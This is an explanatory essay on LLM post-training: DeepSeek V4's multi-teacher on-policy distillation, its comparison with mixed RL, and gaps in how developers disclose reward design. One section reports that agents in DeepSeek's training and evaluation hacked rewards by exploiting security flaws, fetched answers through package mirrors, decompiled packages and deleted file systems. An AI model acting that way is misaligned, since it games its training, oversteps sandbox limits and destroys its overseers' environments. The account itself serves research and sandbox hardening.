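For V4, DeepSeek kept most of V3.2's pipeline but "entirely replaced" the mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation. The process has four steps.

1. For each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or instruction following, DeepSeek fine-tunes a copy of the base model on data from that domain.
2. It trains each copy with GRPO on the domain's own prompts and rewards, which come from programs or from V4's generative reward model. DeepSeek also trains separate specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, each with its own length penalty and context window.
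3. A single student model writes responses to prompts from all the domains.
4. The relevant specialist, acting as teacher, gives its probabilities for the next token at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them.

*DeepSeek-V4* gives the loss as

L = Σ_i w_i · KL(student ‖ teacher_i)

where w_i is the weight of teacher i. More than ten teachers took part. At one position in a response, the divergence is

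KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ_v π_S(v) · log( π_S(v) / π_T(v) )

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary, π_S is the student's probability and π_T the teacher's. It is zero only when the two agree completely. Because the student's own probabilities weight the sum, the largest penalties fall on tokens that the student favors and the teacher considers unlikely.

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) notes that this direction of the divergence tends to make a student concentrate on what its teacher is most confident about. That suits mathematics but may suit poetry less well, because a student can achieve a low loss by learning only one of the teacher's several ways to open a poem.

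DeepSeek explains that the student learns from the specialist relevant to the task. Taken literally, the formula instead has every teacher score every response, which would make the ideal student a weighted geometric average of all the teachers. The coding specialist would then influence how the student writes poems.

Someone therefore still has to route each prompt, now by deciding which teacher handles it. The choice is easy for a mathematics problem. But the refund task needs both correct tool calls and a considerate explanation, and perhaps no single specialist is best at both.

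### Scales disappear, weights remain

Training specialists separately removes much of the problem of putting different rewards on one scale. The mathematics specialist learns from zeros and ones, the writing specialist learns from rubric marks, and the two kinds of reward never appear in the same batch. When DeepSeek combines the specialists, the rewards affect the result only through each teacher's token probabilities. These mean the same thing for every teacher, so a score of 3.7 from a preference model never has to be compared with a pass from a verifier.

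Training separate specialists still leaves the problem of combining rewards within each domain. If a specialist has to write a good poem in exactly 14 lines, its reward must still combine a line-count check with a judge's score, whether through a sum, a gate or a tie-breaking rule.

The developer must still decide how much each domain counts. DeepSeek typically sets each specialist's weight, w_i, according to the specialist's importance. The mix of prompts matters just as much. If 60% of the prompts are mathematics and 20% are writing, equal weights give mathematics three times the influence of writing, and writing would need three times the weight of mathematics to match it. Response length can matter too. If training sums the loss over tokens, a 10,000-token solution contributes 50 times as many terms as a 200-token poem. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Xiaomi and Peking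 University on multi-teacher on-policy distillation, avoids this by dividing each response's loss by the response's length.

The weights in the distillation loss matter because one set of parameters has to imitate all the teachers. If the student could match every teacher exactly on that teacher's prompts, every term in the loss would reach zero and the weights would not affect the result. Distillation still adds up gradients from different tasks, so the tasks can interfere, and the weights help determine which teacher the student copies less faithfully.

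### The whole vocabulary or one sampled token

GLM-5's formula uses only the token that the student wrote. This takes little compute and fits easily into existing RL code, where the difference in log-probabilities replaces the advantage. But that difference is a noisy estimate of the full divergence. Suppose the student is writing a poem that begins "The harbor was", and only three next words are possible.

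| Next word | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage if the student writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| quiet | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.69 |
| dark | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.69 |
| empty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The single-token advantage averages −0.21, which matches the full divergence of 0.21 in size, but its standard deviation is 0.62, about three times as large. One time in ten, the student samples "empty" and gets no training signal at this position. A calculation over all three words lowers the probability of "quiet" and raises that of "dark", whichever word the student samples.

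DeepSeek says the noise in the token-level estimate often makes training unstable, so it used the whole vocabulary for V4. Storing the teacher's values is difficult because, with more than 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a 10,000-token response needs over a billion of them. DeepSeek saves the teacher's much smaller internal state from just before the output layer, and recalculates the full set of values when the student trains on that response. It also sorts the training samples by teacher, so only one teacher's output layer has to be in GPU memory at a time.

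DeepSeek publishes no measurements of the instability, and Ma and colleagues' results give less reason to worry about it. They compared the token-level estimate with a version that uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. On a scale where 0 is the starting model and 1 is the level of the specialists, the token-level version scored 0.94 and the 64-token version 0.91, and training was smooth with both. DeepSeek may still have been right about its own case, because Ma and colleagues used only three teachers and tested 64 tokens rather than the whole vocabulary. Their teachers had also all started from the same checkpoint as the student, so the teachers' and student's probabilities were close to begin with.

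### Qwen3-8B: distillation at a tenth of the cost

Alibaba compared on-policy distillation with RL when training Qwen3-8B on mathematics and code. Distillation from a larger Qwen3 model brought it to 74.4 on AIME'24 in 1,800 GPU hours, while RL brought it to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU hours. One reason for the difference is that distillation gives feedback on every token, while a verifier returns one number for a whole solution.

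These figures strongly support training small models by distillation, but they don't show that a developer should combine rewards this way in its strongest model. Qwen3-8B could learn from a larger model that had already been through RL, and the 1,800 hours cover only the distillation. A developer's strongest model has no such teacher. DeepSeek had to train V4's specialists with RL before distilling them, so distillation added to the compute spent on RL rather than replacing it.

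The comparison also leaves out general tasks. In mathematics, researchers can use an answer key to confirm that the teacher is better than the student, but a writing specialist is only as good as the judge used to train it. If the specialist has learned to end every poem with a lighthouse going dark because the judge scored that ending highly, the student will learn the same ending, and no reward during distillation will penalize it.

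Even in mathematics, a stronger teacher can produce worse results. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist, trained from the same checkpoint as the student, with the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B. With the token-level loss, the student's AIME 2026 score fell from 54.5 before distillation to 51.6, whereas the original specialist had raised it to 65.3. With the 64-token loss, training collapsed and the score was 0.4. The student's responses differed so much from what the larger model would write that the feedback was mostly negative. Alibaba may have avoided this problem by first training its small models on the teachers' responses.

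### Direct comparisons with mixed RL

DeepSeek says distillation largely avoids the performance loss often seen in mixed RL, but its account of V4's post-training includes no ablation, such as a run that trained on the same domains in a mixed stage.

The most direct evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base once and then tried several ways of adding mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. In the table, the mathematics and instruction-following scores are each averages of two tests. The last column uses the scale from 0 (the starting model) to 1 (the specialists).

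| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Separate specialists | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 1 |
| Mixed RL | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 0.88 |
| Successive RL stages | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' responses | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 | 0.82 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 53.7 | 71.3 | 39.6 | 0.33 |
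| Adding the specialists' weight changes | 56.7 | 87.0 | 48.8 | 0.86 |
| On-policy distillation | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 0.94 |

Distillation scored highest overall, but only slightly above mixed RL. The two differed by 0.2 points in mathematics, and mixed RL scored higher on one of the two mathematics tests and one of the two instruction tests. More than 60% of the overall lead comes from software engineering, where the 1.6-point gap is eight of the test's 500 tasks, each attempted once.

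When skills are trained in successive stages, the oldest skill isn't necessarily the one forgotten most. Instruction following was trained first and kept 98% of the gain that a specialist had made. Mathematics was trained second and kept only 57%, with its scores falling during the software stage that followed.

Ma and colleagues also describe distillation as much more sample-efficient than mixed RL, but this comparison excludes the responses used to train the specialists. Distillation plateaued after about 25,000 responses in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. Training each specialist had already taken 150,000 to 175,000 responses, so distillation needed more than mixed RL in total.

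Much of the case for specialists is organizational, and it holds even if a mixed run would produce an equally good model. Separate teams can work on their domains in parallel, each with its own algorithm and settings. If developers discover after a week of training that the writing reward can be hacked, they can restart just the writing specialist, whereas with a mixed run they would have to restart everything.

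All three domains in this comparison have checkable answers, so the comparison doesn't test combining verifiers with a preference model, which is what makes a general RL stage difficult. A preference model that lowers coding performance, as in DeepSeek-R1, could make mixed RL look much worse. But distillation could also pass a preference model's mistakes on to the student.

#### A ceiling at the teachers' level

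A student trained only to imitate its teachers is unlikely to surpass them. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) tested several ways of combining four specialists, each trained from Qwen3-4B-Base on a different kind of reasoning puzzle. Multi-teacher distillation quickly approached the specialists' average score of 44.7 and then leveled off. Mixed RL improved more slowly but reached 47.7. The paper's own method, which strengthens the part of each verifier-driven update that points in the same direction as the specialist's training, reached 58.8. These results suggest that keeping the verifier during the merge can work better than relying on the teachers alone.

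A developer can also repeat the cycle. Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction specialists from the distilled student, then distilled those specialists too, and the overall score rose from 0.94 to 0.99.

#### Skills outside the training data

A model can score well on the tasks it was trained on while getting worse at others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained Qwen3-8B on mixtures of three mathematics datasets and then tested it on harder competition problems. On average, it scored 11.2 points below the original model after multi-teacher distillation and 15.7 points below after mixed RL. The drop may have been smaller with distillation because it changed the weights only about half as much, though the researchers say they haven't established a causal link.

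Broader data helped more than either method. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, training on grade-school mathematics alone lowered the student's scores on the harder tests. When the team replaced a tenth of those problems with more varied ones, the student beat the original model on all five tests.

Wang and colleagues also tested tasks that combine two separately trained skills, which is closer to what the refund task requires. After distillation from a coding teacher and a long-document teacher, the student improved on all three tests of the separate skills. But on coding questions about long documents it scored 44.0, the same as before distillation. Mixed RL scored 46.0, and the two teachers scored 50.0 and 58.0. Across three such pairings, distillation averaged about one point more than mixed RL on the combined tasks, but both fell far short of the best teacher.

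The ranking reversed in a synthetic test with a tiny model and two arithmetic operations. Distillation leveled off at 80% to 90% accuracy on problems combining the operations, and mixed RL later overtook it. A likely reason is that a verifier can still flag wrong answers that result from an imperfect teacher's behavior. Wang and colleagues didn't tune the mixture or the balance of rewards for either method, so careful tuning might change the ranking.

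### V4.1-Flash: the same recipe with more data

DeepSeek kept the new schedule for V4.1-Flash, which it deployed in September 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company introduced no new post-training algorithm, and essentially all the gains came from larger, more varied and more verifiable sets of synthetic tasks and environments.

V4.1-Flash scores 74.2 on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of software engineering, up from 54.4 for V4-Flash. But it also has a new architecture, nearly twice as many parameters and more pretraining data, so comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of the new tasks. The training curves are better evidence, since they show coding scores that keep rising as RL on the synthetic tasks continues. But DeepSeek doesn't show what the same amount of RL would have achieved on the old tasks.

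The final distillation used over 40 teachers, taken from different points in the model's development and sometimes with different architectures. DeepSeek tracked the student's abilities during the run and could change the data mix, the active teachers, and the number of responses in progress for each dataset. The last setting matters because short responses finish first and can crowd long ones out of the early batches. DeepSeek thus adjusted the balance between domains by hand during training, whereas a mixed run controls it partly through the scale of its rewards.

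### Who else has changed, and where mixing survives

Several other developers adopted multi-teacher distillation in 2026. Xiaomi used it for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model that matched or beat its teachers on five of seven tests. Moonshot used nine experts for Kimi K3. KAT-Coder-V2.5 combines five specialists, four for types of agent work or coding and one for general knowledge. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller model, with 0.3 billion parameters and four specialists. It argues for the method on the grounds that joint RL has to reconcile competing updates, while training on one domain after another may make the result depend on the order.

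To guard against forgetting, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses an earlier checkpoint of the student as the teacher for areas that no specialist covers, according to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026). Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea by adding coding prompts with the original model as teacher. The student's score on AIME 2025 rose by 6.7 points, and its score on the grade-school problems it was training on fell by only 0.2 points.

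It is harder to tell which developers have kept a mixed final stage, since those that change nothing have little reason to announce it. On-policy distillation also has alternatives that need less compute. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned training on the teachers' own responses matched multi-teacher distillation, and merging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains. In Ma and colleagues' table, one merging method came within 0.03 of mixed RL, while simple averaging did very badly. *Branch and Consolidate* merges the weights before distillation so that the student starts closer to its teachers.

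Mixing is also used again within the specialists' own training. V4 needed separate specialists for its three levels of reasoning effort. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek trains several levels in one run. It tells the policy how much effort to use and samples responses to each prompt at every level. It subtracts the mean reward separately for each level, so short low-effort answers are never compared with long high-effort ones, and it reduces the length penalty as the requested effort rises. A single run can therefore apply different standards to the same prompt, provided each response is compared only with others held to the same standard.

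## What technical reports leave out about reward design

DeepSeek published the formula that controls reasoning effort in V4.1-Flash, but anyone trying to reproduce it would be missing most of the numbers. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, each response has a length term added to its reward:

−min( C_max, k(b) · ℓ / L_norm ), with k(b) = k₀ · exp( −(b − b_min) / τ )

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, b is the requested effort from 1 to 100, and b_min is the lowest effort used in training. L_norm is a reference length, k₀ sets the overall strength of the length penalty, τ sets how quickly the penalty weakens as effort rises, and C_max caps it. DeepSeek introduces the formula without giving values for the last four.

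The most important missing number is C_max, the cap on the length penalty, because it determines whether the policy can trade correctness for brevity. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0 before the penalty. If C_max is 0.5, even the longest correct answer earns 0.5, which is more than any wrong answer. If C_max is 1.5, a very long correct answer can fall to −0.5 and score below a short wrong answer that lost only 0.1.

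DeepSeek is much more exact about pretraining. It reports a learning rate that, after a short warm-up, stays at 0.00026 until 28 trillion tokens and then falls to a tenth of that by 40 trillion. It also reports the batch size (100.6 million tokens) and even the weight of a minor balancing term (0.0001).

### What a reader would need

To rebuild a mixed reward, a reader would need at least the following.

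| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Reward sources and routing rule | They decide whether a polished wrong solution meets an answer key or a preference model. |
| Task proportions and rollouts per prompt | They set how much each domain shapes the shared weights. |
| Weights, gates and caps | In the example with answers A to D, the wrong answer B gets an advantage of +0.96 under a plain sum and −1.00 under a gate. |
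| Normalization | It decides whether a judge's wide scoring range gives its tasks extra influence. |
| Reward model's size and training data | They affect which mistakes it makes and which of them the policy can exploit. |
| Judge prompts | A judge that scores reports one at a time can be far less accurate than the same judge comparing them. |
| Rubric texts and weights | They show whether the reward penalizes false claims or only counts what is present. |
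| Ablations | Without them, nobody can tell which part of the recipe produced a gain. |
| Reward hacking incidents | They show which rewards failed and how soon. |

This list is incomplete because some rollouts may not reach the update. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that this can happen when the cluster interrupts a job. If the training code restarts unfinished responses from scratch, short responses are more likely to survive, and the model learns to write shorter ones even without a length penalty. For example, if every 1,000 tokens carry a 1% risk of interruption, a 1,000-token response finishes uninterrupted 99% of the time, but a 50,000-token response does so only about 61% of the time. DeepSeek avoids this bias by logging each token as the model generates it, so that an interrupted response can continue where it stopped.

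V4.1-Flash has a related problem, because DeepSeek pauses unfinished rollouts to train on the completed ones, then resumes the paused rollouts with the updated policy. DeepSeek can discard short responses that come back early, and it ignores tokens generated by an outdated version of the policy. A team that copied the reward but skipped these steps could end up with a noticeably different model. DeepSeek deserves credit for describing these steps, which are easy to leave out of an account of rewards because they look like engineering.

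### How five developers compare

The table below covers each developer's published explanation of its rewards. An appendix, an earlier report or released code may fill some of the gaps in the last column. For example, DeepSeek says only that V4's GRPO settings stay close to those in its previous research, so readers have to look for them in older papers.

| Model | What the developer gives | What its explanation leaves open |
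|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | The split between programs and rubric-guided judging, the policy's role as judge, and the form of the distillation loss | The reward for training the judge, the number of human annotations, the rubrics and the teachers' weights |
| Qwen3 | Three kinds of reward, the model used as reference-based judge, and scores before and after general RL | The reward for agent tasks, and what each kind of reward contributed |
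| Kimi K2 | The reward source for each kind of task, the training objective, and the core and prescriptive rubrics | How a ranking becomes a reward, how conflicting rubrics trade off, the data team's rubrics, and a run without the critic's updates |
| Kimi K2.5 | Rules for scoring visual tasks, and the form of the Toggle length limit | The wording of the rubrics and the settings for Toggle |
| GLM-5 | The strengths and weaknesses of three kinds of reward, the mix of domains in reasoning RL, and the formula for cross-stage distillation | Error rates for the three kinds of reward, and scores before and after distillation |
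| MiniMax-M1 | The scales its generative reward models use, how it chose reference answers, and the bias toward length | How often it recalibrated the reward model, and how much shorter responses became |

The technical reports all list their reward sources, but they give much less detail about how the sources are weighted and what happens when one is removed. Most disagreements about mixed rewards concern these two points.

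Rule-based rewards are the easiest to publish, because a precise description of the rule gives another team nearly everything it needs to rebuild the reward. *Kimi K2.5* describes two that another team could build in an afternoon. When the policy copies text from an image, Moonshot scores it by normalized edit distance, which is based on how many characters would have to change. If the policy writes "harbour" for "harbor", one character out of seven is wrong, and a common version of the measure gives 0.86. When the policy outlines an object, the training code fills in the outline and divides its overlap with the correct shape by the total area the two cover.

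Moonshot says K2.5's generative reward models follow "Kimi's internal value criteria" and lists examples such as helpfulness, relevance and an appropriate level of detail. Nearly every developer would endorse that list, but readers can't tell from it whether a two-line reply to someone caring for a parent should score higher than a two-page one, which the reward has to determine. The rubrics Moonshot printed for K2 were more useful because readers could see how they favored confident answers.

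Omitted settings can matter as much as omitted wording. Toggle sets its token budget at a percentile of the lengths of correct solutions, but Moonshot doesn't say which percentile. If five correct solutions have 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, the 25th percentile gives a budget of 2,000 and the 75th gives 8,000. Moonshot's comparison of results with and without Toggle shows that some setting works, but a reader would have to search for it.

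#### Open weights with shorter explanations

Alibaba published a full technical report for Qwen3 in 2025, but Qwen's project page lists a blog post as the reference for each of the open models that followed, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8. Alibaba released the weights of these models, including one with 2.4 trillion parameters, but the page's summary of RL for Qwen3.5 is one line about scaling across "million-agent environments" with increasingly complex tasks.

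Alibaba's researchers still publish detailed work on rewards, including the Skill-RM judge, the rationale-consistency method and the 9 to 1 mix in Qwen-AgentWorld. But readers can't assume that any of these were used in Qwen3.8, because a research paper only shows what a developer knows how to do. The model's own report is where the developer is supposed to disclose which methods it used.

### Reward hacking incidents

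DeepSeek discloses more about how its agents cheat than about the rewards they cheat on. While training V4.1-Flash, it frequently saw agents attempt reward hacking or crash their environments by accident. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws, including a permissions problem in the driver for XFS, a Linux file system, and a memory error in AppArmor, a Linux security tool. Some obtained answers through the servers that mirror software packages. Others deleted critical programs or the whole file system.

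DeepSeek responded by tightening the security profile of each sandbox and setting finer limits on network access. If an agent crashes its environment, the rollout counts as a failure. Counting crashes as failures is safer than sending crashed checks to a more lenient judge, because the policy gains nothing by causing a crash.

The problem continued in evaluation. DeepSeek cut off internet access, removed Git histories that might contain solutions and cleared leftover build files. Agents still looked for exploits, for example by decompiling core Ubuntu packages to find vulnerabilities in CyberGym, a security benchmark.

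These descriptions help other developers secure their sandboxes, but they are less useful for designing a reward, because "frequently" could mean one rollout in ten or one in ten thousand. DeepSeek also doesn't say how many of the attempts earned reward before it blocked them, and only those would have trained the policy to cheat more. DeepSeek's account of R1 was more informative, since it showed the reward rising as programming performance fell.

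### Describing good behavior and rewarding it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish system cards or model cards with their new models, which mainly cover the finished model's performance and safety. Some closed developers say a good deal about the behavior they want. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that explains how its Claude models should act and why, and it uses this document in training. OpenAI's Model Spec is a similar document.

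To turn such a document into a reward, a developer still has to choose prompts, decide whether a judge sees the whole document or a short rubric based on it, write the judge's instructions, pick a scale and set how much the score counts relative to a correctness check. Two developers could truthfully publish the same document, asking the model to be both honest and kind, and still reward different behavior. One could make honesty a gate, so that a comforting but false reply to the caregiver gets no reward. The other could add the honesty and kindness scores, so that enough kindness makes up for a falsehood.

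Publishing a model's intended behavior gives outsiders a standard they can test the model against, even if they know nothing about the reward. If the model falls short, though, they can't tell whether the judge misapplied the standard, another reward outweighed the judge's, or the training prompts never covered the situation.

### Open recipes

The Allen Institute for AI discloses more about its training. It released the training data and code for Tülu 3 along with the models, so outsiders know details such as the reward for a correct answer (10) and the effect of different KL penalties. For Olmo 3, released in November 2025, it published data, code and checkpoints from each stage of development. The RL for Olmo 3 covers mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, and uses a language-model judge for chat, so it is an example of a mixed reward.

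NVIDIA takes a similar approach with Nemotron 3. Its stated policy is to release the weights, training software, recipes and all the data it has the right to redistribute. That condition is reasonable, but it can exclude licensed prompts or purchased human preferences that a mixed reward depends on.

Code is especially valuable because it contains decisions that papers often leave out. A paper may say that it "normalizes rewards", while the code shows whether that means dividing by the standard deviation of the group or of the batch. The code also shows what happens when a judge returns an invalid score. Open data and code let other researchers run ablations that the original team skipped, if they have enough compute. Few groups can repeat a long RL run on a large model.

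### Transparency scores and legal duties

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores major developers on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers had changed some indicators. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index covers topics from training data to the model's effects on society, so a high score doesn't mean that a developer has disclosed enough for others to rebuild its rewards.

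The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering rewards directly, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, their key design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimize for. A voluntary code of practice includes a standard form for this information.

But the documentation goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, and these bodies must protect trade secrets. Companies that build products on a model receive separate information to help them understand its capabilities and limits. The public gets a summary of the training content. Developers that release a model under a free and open license are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

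It is unclear how much detail about rewards this will produce, even for the authorities. A developer asked what its model optimizes for could reply that it is "optimized for accuracy and helpfulness", but a regulator investigating why the model flatters its users would need the rubrics, the judge's prompt and the weights.

### Why developers hold back

Competition is the most obvious reason that reports leave out details of reward design. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details such as the training method. Developers that release weights face the same competitive pressure.

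The argument is stronger for tasks than for formulas, because tasks are expensive to build and a competitor who received them for free would save a great deal. DeepSeek credits V4.1-Flash's gains to its tasks and environments. It describes how it makes them but not how many it has. For coding tasks, one agent checks that a software project can run and be tested automatically, picks a starting point in the project's history, and writes the evaluation points. Another prepares the environment and removes traces of the solution. Several agents then attempt the task, and an inspector looks for errors and ways to cheat. A repair agent fixes what the inspector finds, and the task goes through the checks again.

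Some of the tasks also come from work sessions that employees and outside partners chose to share. Publishing those could expose confidential code or business information, which is a good reason to withhold the tasks but not the rule for scoring them. DeepSeek trains the model that constructs tasks to make them both difficult and correct. Publishing how it combines these two goals would reveal nothing about its partners. The method matters to other researchers because a task with a broken test is extremely difficult. If each quality is scored from 0 to 1 and difficulty has three times the weight of correctness, adding the scores gives 3 to a broken task that nobody can pass and 2.5 to a sound task of medium difficulty. Multiplying the scores gives the broken task 0.

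Another argument, that publishing a reward would help people game it, is weak for ordinary users. Someone who knows that K2's critic penalizes opening compliments can't change K2's weights by sending it a message. The argument is stronger for safety rubrics, which may have to spell out dangerous material, and for judges that a developer also uses as filters on the finished product. A published rubric could also end up in the pretraining data of a later model, which might then recognize the criteria its judge applies.

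Secrecy doesn't protect the reward from the policy being trained, however, because the policy gets thousands of scored attempts and can learn a judge's weaknesses from the scores alone. It also shuts out people who might notice those weaknesses first. Mahmoud and colleagues needed both the criteria and the weights to work out that about 90% of the weight in their medical and science rubrics rewarded the presence of content. With the same information, an outside reader could do this calculation for a developer's rubrics in minutes.

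Length is a fair reason to keep some material out of the main text, since a developer with a separate rubric for every prompt can't print them all. But it can release the rubrics as files, or publish a random sample of a few hundred, and the most important settings take up very little room. DeepSeek, for example, could complete its description of the length penalty by adding four numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* does include the full instruction that asks the model for maximum reasoning effort and the exact format of its tool calls. Users need both to run the model, which probably explains DeepSeek's choice of what to print better than length does.

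### Which claims outsiders can check

Anyone with enough hardware can check claims about what a model does if its weights are released. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash scores between 65.5 and 74.2 on DeepSWE v1.1 across eight configurations of six agent frameworks, and it gives the sampling settings, context length, step limit and number of attempts per task. Increasing the requested effort from 25 to 100 raises the model's average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1 to 76.3 and uses roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. Other teams can rerun both experiments. *Kimi K3* announces the release of the full weights partly to support this kind of research.

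Claims about causes are much harder to check. DeepSeek suggests that V4.1-Flash works across frameworks because its training data was varied. The scores are consistent with that, but testing it would require a second model trained on less varied data. The weights alone aren't enough to check DeepSeek's larger claim about its tasks and environments either, because that would require a training run on the old tasks.

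Training teams of agents raises the same problem. DeepSeek rewards its agents for completing the task, adds a bonus for delegating and communicating, and subtracts a penalty for the time the work would take. It calculates that time from the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. If a lead agent plans for 10 minutes, two teammates work in parallel for 20 and 30 minutes, and the lead then reviews for 5, the chain is 45 minutes long, although the agents did 65 minutes of work in total.

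Teams beat single agents at every time limit DeepSeek tried. On a filtered version of ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, teams succeeded in 30.0% of attempts within eight hours, compared with 20.4% for a single agent. DeepSeek calls these results preliminary, and it compared the strongest configurations it had observed of each kind. Several agents can do more work than one in eight hours, so the result doesn't show that the bonus or the penalty helped. DeepSeek gives neither the weights of the two terms nor a comparison without them. It doesn't mention whether the bonus fades during training, as Moonshot's reward for creating subagents does. If it doesn't fade, agents could keep earning it for messages that the task doesn't need.

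DeepSeek's claim that V4 is a robust judge can be checked only partly. Because the policy is its own judge, researchers can give the released model a rubric and some responses and compare its verdicts with those of people. This test would be useful and inexpensive by the field's standards. But the training rollouts were scored by specialist models, which DeepSeek later distilled into the final model, so the test would examine a different network. It would also use the researchers' own rubrics and prompts, so a poor result could mean either that the judge is weak or that the rubrics or prompts were unsuitable.
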